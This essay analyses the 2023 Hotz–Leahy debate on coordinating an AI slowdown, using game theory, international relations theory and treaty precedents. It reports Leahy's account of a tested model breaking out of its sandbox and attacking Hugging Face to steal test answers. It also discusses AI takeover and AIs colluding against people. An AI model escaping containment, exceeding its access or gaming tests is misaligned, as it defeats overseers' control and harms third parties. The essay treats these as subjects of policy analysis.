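# Hotz and Leahy on whether the world can agree to slow AI

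## What Hotz and Leahy said about coordination in 2023

In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz and the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy debated the risks of artificial intelligence for 90 minutes on Tim Scarfe's podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. They spent much of the time on how fast AI might improve and whether anyone can make it care about people. But they kept returning to the political question of whether a very large number of people can agree not to build something dangerous, and what they would have to give up to enforce the agreement.

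Hotz became known for breaking the locks on the iPhone and then on Sony's PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him over the PlayStation. He later founded comma, which makes driver-assistance hardware, and in 2023 he was starting another company to build computers and software for AI. In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that released some of the earliest open-source large language models, and in 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

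Coordination here means several parties each giving up something they could gain alone, because all of them do better if all give it up. A party defects when it breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Courts and police can punish defection within a country, but no higher authority has the power to enforce promises between states. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, and they don't use the word to mean disorder. A slowdown agreement is a commitment among states or companies to delay or limit the development of more capable AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

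### Peace between strangers

Hotz, who spoke first, said that political decisions might slow AI down or speed it up a little, but only a catastrophe would stop the amount of intelligence in the world from growing. He thought people could still influence who held it, and he feared a few entities with "godlike powers" far more than he feared machines. He also argued that people cooperate in order to get the better of somebody else. His example was the founding of the United States, in which some people banded together, raised an army and declared themselves free.

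Leahy agreed with most of this but said that on one point he was, unusually for him, the more optimistic of the two. He argued that coordination "is a technology" that people can improve like any other. As evidence, he said that two men who have never met can share a room peacefully, while two male chimpanzees from rival bands are likely to fight if they meet in the forest. He also described a video from a parliament, in Eastern Europe he thought, where a large man screamed into a politician's face and nobody threw a punch. He guessed that two hundred years earlier there would have been punches and probably gunshots. He credited the change to institutions, which people who live inside them stop noticing, rather than to human goodness. For AI, he wanted a new institution that would give its members selfish reasons to cooperate.

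Hotz attributed the same peace to fear. He had moved to Berkeley in 2014 to join the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and had come away thinking that its members had "a very poor grip on the practicalities of politics". He said that a chimpanzee in a fight at least stands a chance, while a man who comes up against the FBI has none. In his view, nobody in that parliament threw a punch because overwhelming force, backed by a great deal of propaganda, had conditioned everyone not to think of it. He accepted that force works as a means of coordination, saying that one man with a gun can coordinate ten people without guns and that a single superintelligent AI that made everybody cower could coordinate the world.

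The parliament video cannot show whether the people in the room accept the rules or fear the police, because they would look the same in either case. Hotz's own example, the FBI, also supports both views, since it consists of thousands of people who mostly do not know one another yet act together. An account that uses the FBI to explain civil peace must therefore also explain how the people in the FBI coordinate.

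Leahy then asked who lives in less fear, the median American or the median Somali. Hotz said the American. Leahy found that odd because, he said, Somalia has no government and so should have less tyranny. (Somalia has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, though a weak one, so the example fits less well than he suggested.) Hotz replied, without addressing fear, "In Somalia, you have a chance. In America, you do not." He said he would rather worry about a neighbour with a rocket launcher than live under an absolutely tyrannical government.

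Asked why he did not live in Somalia, Hotz compared himself to a tiger choosing between a decent zoo and the wild. In the zoo it gets chopped meat every day and grows fat, while in the wild it has to hunt and may starve. Hotz said nearly every tiger will choose the zoo, and gives up being a tiger by doing so. Only a strong tiger would refuse, and he said he was not that strong. He saw wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system so that a person feels content whatever happens, as the extreme version of the same choice. He also had a more practical reason for living in America, which was that it gave him a better chance of building an AI that could put him on a spaceship and get him away from everyone. If both countries were going to stay as they are, he might choose Somalia.

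Leahy asked whether it would be all right if some tigers got tired of the wild and agreed to build a zoo together. "Sure," said Hotz, but "that's not where zoos come from". Leahy conceded the historical point. He said that much that is good in modern societies came about as a side effect, and that democracies did well in the First World War because democracy raises large armies. He wanted a world in which people who value different things can trade, so that the tiger who prefers the wild can have it. Hotz thought that no system will ever sell you something that threatens it.

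Hotz conceded that governments solve some problems to everyone's benefit, but he worried about rivals who don't join in. He argued that a country that spends its surplus on leisure will lose a war to one that spends it on production, and he named China as the likely winner. Leahy answered that a sufficiently dominant country can safely be lazy. That is true, but it would not reassure a country whose lead is small.

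### The kitchen device

Later the two argued about whether to publish powerful AI for anyone to use, as Hotz wanted. Hotz conceded that some of the people who got it would be murderous, but he compared it to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that he considers a great good even though terrorists use it. Leahy said that everything then depended on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking easier than protecting. As an extreme case, he proposed a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen from pliers and duct tape, and that would destroy the universe with no possible defence. He asked whether Hotz would still want power spread widely if such a weapon existed.

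"We're dead no matter what," said Hotz. Perhaps, he added, that is why nobody has seen any other civilisations.

Leahy objected that Hotz was choosing a policy for the worlds in which defence is possible and disregarding the others, which makes sense only if the others are hopeless. If people could survive in some of them by cooperating, those worlds should count in deciding what to do now, before anyone knows which kind of world this is. Leahy thought such worlds exist, because people might coordinate well enough that nobody builds the device, or at least that nobody builds it before humanity has spread to other stars.

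Hotz thought the only way to get enough coordination to slow AI was "some unbelievable degree of tyranny". He said he would rather die than live in a world like that.

Leahy increased the size of the group one step at a time. He asked whether he and Hotz could agree not to destroy the planet, and Hotz said yes. Hotz said yes again when Leahy included Scarfe, then set his limit: "Within a Dunbar number, I think you can." The number is about 150, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can keep up. Leahy said he could get a good many more people than that to sign a pact against annihilating the planet. Hotz never explained why the limit should fall there. He went on to say that few modern people understand any science, and that he would bet on a man from 20,000 years ago against the average modern one. The natural defence of his limit is that people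 who know each other notice cheating and care what the others think of them, while strangers need some substitute. The dispute is over whether that substitute has to be terror.

The kitchen device is a harder case for Leahy than he seemed to notice. Agreement among "quite a lot of people" is not enough when one defector among eight billion ends everything. Enforcing a pact against such a weapon would require monitoring every kitchen on Earth, which is difficult to picture without something Hotz could fairly call tyranny. AI in 2023 was different by Leahy's own figures. Earlier in the debate he had guessed that more than a hundred actors had enough compute (the processing power used to train or run AI systems) to "break the world" if they also had the right software. That number is close to the size of group in which Hotz accepted that voluntary agreement was possible. The comparison is rough,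 since these actors are companies and states, not acquaintances, and their number rises as chips get cheaper. Still, it suggests that the number of parties who must agree matters more to the argument than either man acknowledged.

Leahy mainly replied that restricting people is different from tyrannising them. He said that by joining the coalition against the doomsday device, "I take a hit as a free man", because he may no longer build one. He thought this was a small loss that a person could accept freely. Hotz said the comparison with AI was false, because a bomb only destroys and AI could do enormous good. Leahy answered that AI is general-purpose, so if a doomsday device is possible, AI can help somebody find it. Hotz replied that people are general-purpose too, and Leahy agreed. He said that with its present institutions, humanity will sooner or later build such a device and someone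 will set it off. In his view, AI brings that day closer and only better coordination can hold it back.

Hotz accepted both premises, that the device is coming and that AI hastens it, and asked Leahy to tell him more about pausing. It was the best question of the evening for Leahy's side, but Leahy did not take it up. He said the reason to pause was that AI might go rogue, and the two argued at length over what "alignment" means. He did not describe verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Nor did he discuss breakout, in which one party stops complying and rushes to gain a decisive capability before the others can respond. Both men had said they could support some form of compute cap, a legal limit on the compute that one training run or one organisation may use, but neither connected the cap to the pact.

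Leahy closed by saying that "we can make choices and things aren't predetermined". He did not know how to save the world but meant to try anyway. Hotz said that they would both be alive to see who was right.

### Possibility and price

Hotz and Leahy discussed whether people can coordinate on the scale that a doomsday technology would require and, if they can, whether the result would be worth what they would give up for it. The two speakers seldom kept these questions separate.

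Hotz's "I'd rather die" answers the second question. On the first, he conceded a lot. He said that tyranny would produce coordination, and that governments solve some problems to everyone's benefit. He said outright that the politics he associated with Leahy's side was possible, then added, "I would love to live in these sort of worlds, but we don't." He denied only the narrower claim that large groups of strangers can coordinate without someone dominating them.

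Leahy never argued that tyranny would be justified. In his opening statement, he had said that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would be worse than one that wiped people out by accident. So both men held that some kinds of rule are worse than extinction. Their values look closer than the slogans suggest, and they disagree mostly about a factual question: whether agreement on that scale requires tyranny.

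Hotz used the word "tyranny" very broadly, applying it both to the government he was then living under and to an imagined AI that rules the planet through fear. Someone who finds the FBI tolerable could accept everything he said about force and still think a pact enforced that way was well worth having. He also argued that delay carries its own risk, complaining that cautious people compare AI with a world that has no risk, when nuclear weapons could end things at any minute. That is a reasonable point about baselines, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark some fifteen minutes later that the world had become very stable and that its stability scared him. He may be able to hold both views if the danger of war is high and the number of independent powers is low, but a pause looks different depending on which of them worries him more.

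Neither man named a treaty in the debate. Leahy's evidence was about individuals who do not hit each other, which is hard to extend to governments because individuals have police above them and governments do not. He could have supported the extension by arguing that states have made and kept agreements about dangerous technology before, and that anarchy leaves states room to choose how they treat one another. His position implies both arguments, but he did not make them. He came closest to citing a precedent in an interview that Ashby (2026) summarised in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, where he compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and building it to mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first.

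### Where each man stands in late 2026

Leahy now works on coordination full time. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, as its US director. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, made the same demand in TIME in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Leahy wants the ban to be global, which in practice means a treaty or something very like one. He asked for less in 2023, when he told Hotz he wanted a pause of a couple of years and a temporary limit on compute.

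His argument has also changed. According to Ashby, he now calls superintelligence an adversary and says that any nation that builds it will be destroyed, even the first. He puts the time left at two to three years and is not sure that the point of no return is still ahead. As evidence, he cites an incident in which, by his account, a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. If he is right that the builder always loses, joining a ban is a much smaller sacrifice than joining the pact of 2023, because members give up nothing worth having. The difficulty is then persuading governments that he is right, since one that expects to control what it builds will still see an advantage in defecting.

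Hotz has moved further, mostly within five months. He blogs as geohot and describes the blog as a home for poorly researched ideas, so it records his moods as much as his positions. In July 2026, *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) dismissed a scenario of the AI future. Hotz wrote that he had once believed in a sudden takeoff, but that making hardware had changed his mind. He argued that chips take three months to make however clever the designer is, and that "You cannot take over the world with tokens." The next day's post, *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026), was cheerful about the new models and scornful of people who talk about a closing window. In it, he offered to bet everything he had that no AI would change the world in a flash.

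By 17 November, Hotz was no longer cheerful. In *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026), he accused Anthropic of working toward a singleton, one AI with power over everyone else, and predicted that the attempt would lead to a third world war. He feared it was too late to change course. He said he had not believed in AI doom before because he thought nobody capable of building such a thing would be stupid enough to do it. This is surprising, since he had told Leahy that everyone is trying to scam everyone. His earlier calm seems to have rested partly on an expectation that capable people would hold back without being forced to.

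His ranking of outcomes has not changed. In 2023 he called mass wireheading worse than a big war in which everyone dies, and in November 2026 he preferred a world war to a takeover that nobody could resist.

Hotz published *AI is Now Smarter than Me* on 30 November 2026. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each beaten him at some kind of programming he is good at, and he wrote that this made him take AI safety more seriously. He still thought it unlikely that anyone would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, but "it's not 0". He observed that much of the world's software is badly optimised, so improving it could cause a sudden jump in what existing hardware can do. Leahy had described a similar route to a sudden takeoff to him in 2023, when Hotz said he would be shocked by an improvement of a millionfold or more.

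In the debate, Hotz said that anything resembling a pause would turn out worse than giving the technology to everybody. He later said, "If we could somehow magically pause AI, I'd be onboard", but he expected a real pause to centralise power, and he would rather take his chances with nature than with tyrannical people. He also wished for better institutions, and linked to an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to show the sort of person he would like to run them.

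## Whether large-scale agreement requires tyranny

Hotz told Leahy that people could agree not to destroy the planet only in a group of about 150. There are more states than that, and no police force has authority over them. If strangers keep their word only because they fear a ruler, a slowdown agreement among states should be hopeless. Game theorists have worked out when parties with no ruler will keep a promise out of self-interest.

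### How a promise can hold without a ruler

Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back on AI or to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily, take more risk and neither gets ahead. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the countries play it only once, promising to hold back doesn't help, because each gains by breaking the promise.

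Repetition can change the result. Suppose the countries play in every period, with no known last one, and each holds back until it catches the other cheating, after which it races for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next period compared with this one. Keeping the agreement for ever is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A cheater who goes unnoticed for k periods collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards, which is worth

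[5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k]/(1 − δ).

Restraint is stable when cheating is worth no more than keeping the agreement. That requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The victim will punish a cheater without being forced to, because racing is its best reply to a country that races.

| Periods before anyone notices the cheating (k) | Lowest δ if cheating pays 5 | Lowest δ if cheating pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
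| 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

If a period is a year, a government that expects to hide its cheating for three years will still keep the agreement as long as it values next year at least 79 percent as much as this year. Many governments could probably manage that. If the prize is 50, the government must discount the future by less than about 1.5 percent a year, and few are that patient.

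Doubt that the agreement will last lowers δ, just as impatience does. A government that sees a 30 percent chance each year of the agreement collapsing for some unrelated reason has a δ of at most 0.7, so it will cheat if it thinks it can hide for three years. Pessimism about agreements therefore makes them more likely to fail.

Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, explained cooperation between states largely by how far their interests overlap, how much future consequences matter to them and how many states are involved. They added that perceptions are often decisive, and that reciprocity works better under some institutions than others. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that a state can reciprocate only if it can recognise cheating. He also thought governments could make cooperation more likely, for example by changing the payoffs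 or by starting with fewer parties.

But caring about the future can also make states hold out for better terms, as James Fearon argued in 1998, according to Wikisum's notes on *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*. A freeze on AI at present levels would favor whichever country was ahead, so the other would have good reason to hold out while both kept building.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom found voluntary arrangements in groups much larger than Hotz's limit of 150. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities of between 50 and 15,000 people who shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation water, some of which had managed it for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. In the communities that lasted, members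 watched one another or hired monitors who answered to them, and penalties started small, so enforcement fell far short of terror. However, Ostrom's villagers could count each other's cows, lived under a state, and did not face destruction from a single violation.

### When the first cheater wins

The repeated game depends on being able to punish cheating later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted this would be possible in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country a few months behind on the most powerful AI might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement and race ahead, and would fear that the other was about to do the same. He therefore expected any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be extremely unstable.

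In the model, a cheater who wins for good collects 5 in every period and never drops to 1. That beats 3 in every period for any value of δ, however patient the players are. An agreement can then survive only if the others catch and stop the cheater before the breakout is complete, or if winning is worth less than it seems. A two-year breakout leaves time for inspectors to notice and governments to respond, but a two-month breakout may not.

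The value of the prize depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. Suppose a breakout brings lasting control with probability q and otherwise destroys the country that tried it, for a payoff of 0 from then on. If control is worth 5 a period, restraint is better whenever q is below 60 percent, whatever δ is. If control is worth 50, q has to be below 6 percent. Leahy now says that superintelligence will destroy any nation that builds it, which amounts to setting q at zero. Even if most governments believed him, the dilemma would remain if one government was confident it could keep control, because the others would have to worry about what it was building.

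In August 2023 Hotz had a different reason to doubt a breakout. *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023) estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of compute (a zettaflop is 10²¹ operations a second), against 160,000 for all the world's people. Closing the gap would take about 16 doublings, or more than 60 years at his rate of one every four years. He concluded that the rise of thinking machines would be slow and predictable. If so, an agreement should be fairly easy to keep, since cheaters would need decades to benefit, but he did not draw that conclusion. Total compute was also a poor guide to what machines could do. Three years later, machines still had far less of it than people, yet models were beating him at programming.

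How tempting a breakout looks also depends on the offence-defence balance. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) started from the problem that steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. He argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated does them little harm and cheating gains them little. He also argued that the problem eases when defending is easier than attacking, and eases further when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to do badly on this last condition, because a data centre that designs medicines can use the same chips as one that trains a weapon, and a rival counting chips from outside cannot tell the two apart.

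### What Wendt meant by anarchy

The payoffs above are assumptions, and international relations scholars disagree about where such payoffs come from. The idea that anarchy is a choice, which appeals to people on Leahy's side, comes from this dispute.

In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) argued against Kenneth Waltz, whose work dominated the field, that anarchy alone does not make states compete and rely only on themselves. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz had argued that anarchy permits war because nothing prevents it, while human nature or politics inside an aggressive state pushes towards a particular war. By *Theory of International Politics* (1979), as Wendt read him, Waltz thought anarchy alone was enough to produce competition and self-reliance. Britain and the Soviet Union both had missiles that could reach the United States, but only the Soviet ones alarmed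 Washington, because of how the governments had come to see one another. Those views depended on how the governments had treated one another.

This does not mean states can leave anarchy, or its dangers, whenever they like. Wendt wrote that each member of a competitive system has to face it as a fact, since it rewards those who compete and punishes those who don't. Governments also have commitments to voters and allies that make their old roles hard to abandon. He took seriously the realist argument that one predator will beat a hundred pacifists, but thought the damage depends on the relations the others have already built. States that see their security as shared defend the victim together, but if they already distrust one another, a defensive alliance is hard to form and may fall apart once the predator has gone. For AI, this suggests that a coalition against breakout has to exist before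 anyone attempts one.

Realists have not accepted the argument. In a reply titled after Wendt's slogan, Fiammenghi calls the slogan trivially true and traces Wendt's reading of Waltz to an earlier critic, Richard Ashley. Realists usually answer that even peaceful states arm, because they cannot read each other's intentions. Wendt's later book, *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), describes three cultures of anarchy, in which states treat one another as enemies, rivals or friends, and four factors that can move states from one culture to another. One factor is common fate, which Leahy appeals to when he warns that everyone loses. The appeal may be a good one, but France and Germany needed decades to stop being enemies, and Leahy thinks there are two or three years left.

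### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

States at least want to survive, so threats can influence them. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, considered people who do not care whether they survive. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Leahy's kitchen device was a more extreme version of this example.

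Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 users. No value of δ would make them keep an agreement, because they don't care about later losses. Halving their number would help little, since one user is enough with the most destructive technologies. The police would therefore have to stop every attack before it happened.

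To show what that might take, Bostrom described a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that never stop recording. Software would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or the police. He calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Every country would have to take part, and he compared one that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

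Bostrom's argument supports Hotz better than anything Hotz offered himself. It describes a plausible kind of technology for which the only general remedy is something most people would call tyranny. Bostrom did not recommend that remedy outright. He left open whether such a technology exists and whether the protection would be worth the harms. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he also pointed out that building such a system takes years, while warning of the danger might come only days ahead, so waiting for proof may leave too little time to build it.

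Bostrom described a separate category of danger, in which only a few powerful actors can cause the catastrophe but have strong reasons to do so. His example was a nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives. Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent this and may make it worse, since governments with tight control at home have fought the bloodiest wars. Prevention requires some way of binding states. Bostrom thought that meant strong global governance, and doubted that states would improvise it in a crisis. The repeated game gives somewhat more reason for hope, because in it a few states can bind one another if they can detect cheating quickly and the prize is not too large.

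### How few parties, and for how long

As long as the most capable AI needs enormous data centres, a slowdown agreement would have to bind only a few actors, namely the states and companies that can build those data centres and the makers of their chips. Everyone else could keep using their computers and would not have to wear a camera.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts took this thought furthest in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She observed that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and say AI poses a huge risk. If the four agreed they wanted to pause together, she asked, would it really not happen? She granted that they would also need China's leader, but asked whether he was beyond reason or wanted nothing they could offer.

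Her questions are useful because people often cite an arms race as if nobody in particular were running it. Four men who know one another are well within Hotz's limit. But she says little about the harder question of why they haven't paused. Perhaps they don't believe the danger is as great as they say, or perhaps each expects somebody else to carry on. A pause by four companies also gives a fifth more to gain by continuing, and investors may replace a chief executive who stops. Her post shows that only a few people must agree to start a pause, but more must keep to it, and nobody has shown that their number will stay manageable.

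The number of people an agreement must cover will grow if the hardware requirement falls. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that better software cuts the number by two thirds every year. It would need about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. By then the agreement would have to cover anyone with a good desktop computer, and Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would apply. Leahy described such a case in the debate, an undiscovered algorithm that would need no more compute than a phone. Publishing a finished system would have the same effect immediately, because copying it costs far less than training it. The reply to Hotz is therefore sound only for a limited time. An agreement could lengthen that time by slowing research on software as well as hardware, but it would then restrict what researchers may study and publish, and Hotz's word "tyranny" would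 start to fit.

Even a pact among a few states relies on force inside each of them, because a government can't promise that its companies will stop unless it can make them stop. This doesn't require any new power over ordinary people, since governments already license banks and nuclear plants. But Hotz, who calls the present American government tyrannical, would be right to say that countries can make such a pact without a world ruler only because each country has a ruler of its own.

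### Many AIs instead of one

Hotz wanted to give the technology to everyone and let rivals check one another. He told Leahy that a single AI a hundred times smarter than people could take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but not if an equally capable AI were guarding Azure. He thought a single discovery might give someone a tenfold advantage, and that the world could absorb this if the discoverer published the discovery at once, before the government came to take it.

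A real strength of the proposal is that a company has less reason to race in secret if everyone will have the same system next month. But an owner with a million chips can do far more with the same software than an owner with one, so Hotz proposed that no organisation should hold more than half of the world's compute, or perhaps more than a fifth. Somebody would have to count the world's chips and make the largest owners obey, including governments. When Leahy pointed out that some companies also had much better software than the public, Hotz suggested forcing them to publish it. Hotz offered his proposal as an alternative to coordination, but these measures would require a good deal of coordination and some coercion.

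Leahy's main objection was that rivals can check one another only if defence is possible. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous system has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, and that nobody can stop an attack once it begins. With 100 holders, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 percent a year. With 10,000 holders, a catastrophe in any given year is almost certain. If defenders can usually stop an attack, more holders may make everyone safer, as Hotz expected. He conceded in the debate that it was unclear whether AI would favour attack or defence. That uncertainty makes open release a gamble, and nobody can recall a system once thousands of people have copied it.

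Another danger is that the AIs will stop checking one another. Hotz debated this later the same month with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Yudkowsky expected superintelligent AIs to find ways to cooperate with each other and leave people out. Hotz expected them to fight forever, and thought this was good for people. The next day Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure" complex systems in the real world could not cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

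Hotz knew of a result that seems to refute him. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had shown that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even when they play only once. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Hotz replied that nobody can prove such things about real AIs, which are masses of numbers, and that he would never give his code to someone he was negotiating with.

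This kind of cooperation does not always need proof. By 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who discussed the subject in AXRP's episode *49* (2026), had designed programs that simulate each other instead. Each program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The small probability keeps the simulations from nesting forever, and two such programs always cooperate. Hotz's point about code still holds, because each side must know that the program it received is the one the other will run. States checking an arms agreement face much the same difficulty.

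AIs may overcome that difficulty more easily than states do, because one AI can copy or inspect another in ways no government can with a rival. Hotz's position depends on the difficulty lasting indefinitely for AIs. If it doesn't, his many competing AIs could form a single coalition that excludes people, which is close to the concentration of power he wanted open release to prevent.

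## What past treaties on dangerous technology show

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies for more than a century, and Hotz and Leahy could each have found support in the results.

| Case | Parties that mattered most | How visible cheating is | What members gave up | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 (ozone-depleting chemicals) | A small group of producing countries | High: the gases show up in air samples | Useful chemicals with substitutes | Trade limits, aid | About 99% phased out |
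| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (nuclear weapons) | Five nuclear powers and a few dozen countries able to follow them | Medium | The option of a bomb | Inspections, sanctions, sometimes air strikes | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mainly Russia and the US | Medium | Weapons of limited military use | Inspections | All declared stocks destroyed by July 2023 |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing, since 1997 | Countries with advanced fertility laboratories | Low | Procedures few people want | National law, professional disgrace | No confirmed clone, three known edited children |
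| Baruch Plan, 1946 (atomic energy) | US and Soviet Union | Low | For the US, a monopoly; for the Soviet Union, its own bomb | UN penalties with no veto | Never agreed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US and Soviet Union | Very low | Weapons the US thought it could do without | Almost none | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Five navies | High | Battleships | None | Held for about 14 years |
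| Landmine ban, 1997 | Countries with hostile neighbours | Medium | A cheap defence | Very weak | Five European withdrawals begun in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | Two | High | Warheads above a cap | Threat to respond in kind | Expired in February 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons talks, since 2013 | Large arms producers | Low: the autonomy is in software | Nothing so far | None | Rules due within two years |

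### Where restraint has held

The Montreal Protocol is Leahy's best example. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Over the next few years they turned the cut into a ban and extended the treaty to other chemicals. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of these substances, according to the UN Environment Programme. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stood to make money from the substitutes.

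Some manufacturers still broke the ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government closed illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The cheating went on for about six years before anyone exposed it, even though stations around the world sample the air. It did little damage, because the cheaters gained only cheaper foam insulation and a delay in the ozone layer's recovery was tolerable. A secret six-year head start in AI would be much more serious.

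Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. But inspectors can only confirm the destruction of what a government admits to having. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but in 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

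The nuclear record is better than informed people expected. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. At the start of 2026, nine countries had them, with about 12,187 weapons between them, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kennedy was giving a warning, not a careful estimate, and some countries would have held back without a treaty because bombs are expensive and they had allies to protect them. Still, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. More recently, however, SIPRI found in its 2026 yearbook that states are relying more on nuclear weapons, reversing decades of effort.

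Restraint can also work without a global treaty. Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, while none explicitly permitted it. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His case shows that a determined scientist needs little to act alone. Cloning and embryo editing are also a weaker precedent for AI than they seem, because a cloned or edited child gives no country an advantage over its rivals.

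### Where it has failed

The first plan to control nuclear weapons resembles an AI agreement because the technology was new, very few parties mattered and one of them was ahead. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both positions were sensible. The Americans would not disarm on a promise, and the Soviets would not accept inspectors while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb. The plan failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

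*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance with an AI ban. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent because it provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992.

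The case also casts doubt on Leahy's hope that governments will choose not to build superintelligence once they understand the danger. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because he thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for germs that might spread out of control. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons and heard the same arguments, but they built biological weapons anyway.

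The naval treaties ended because Japan wanted a higher rank among the naval powers, not because of secret cheating. A battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide, and the five signatories mostly kept to their limits on battleships for over a decade. But the Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain or the United States, and Japanese naval officers resented this. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. While they lasted, the treaties saved a good deal of money and postponed an arms race.

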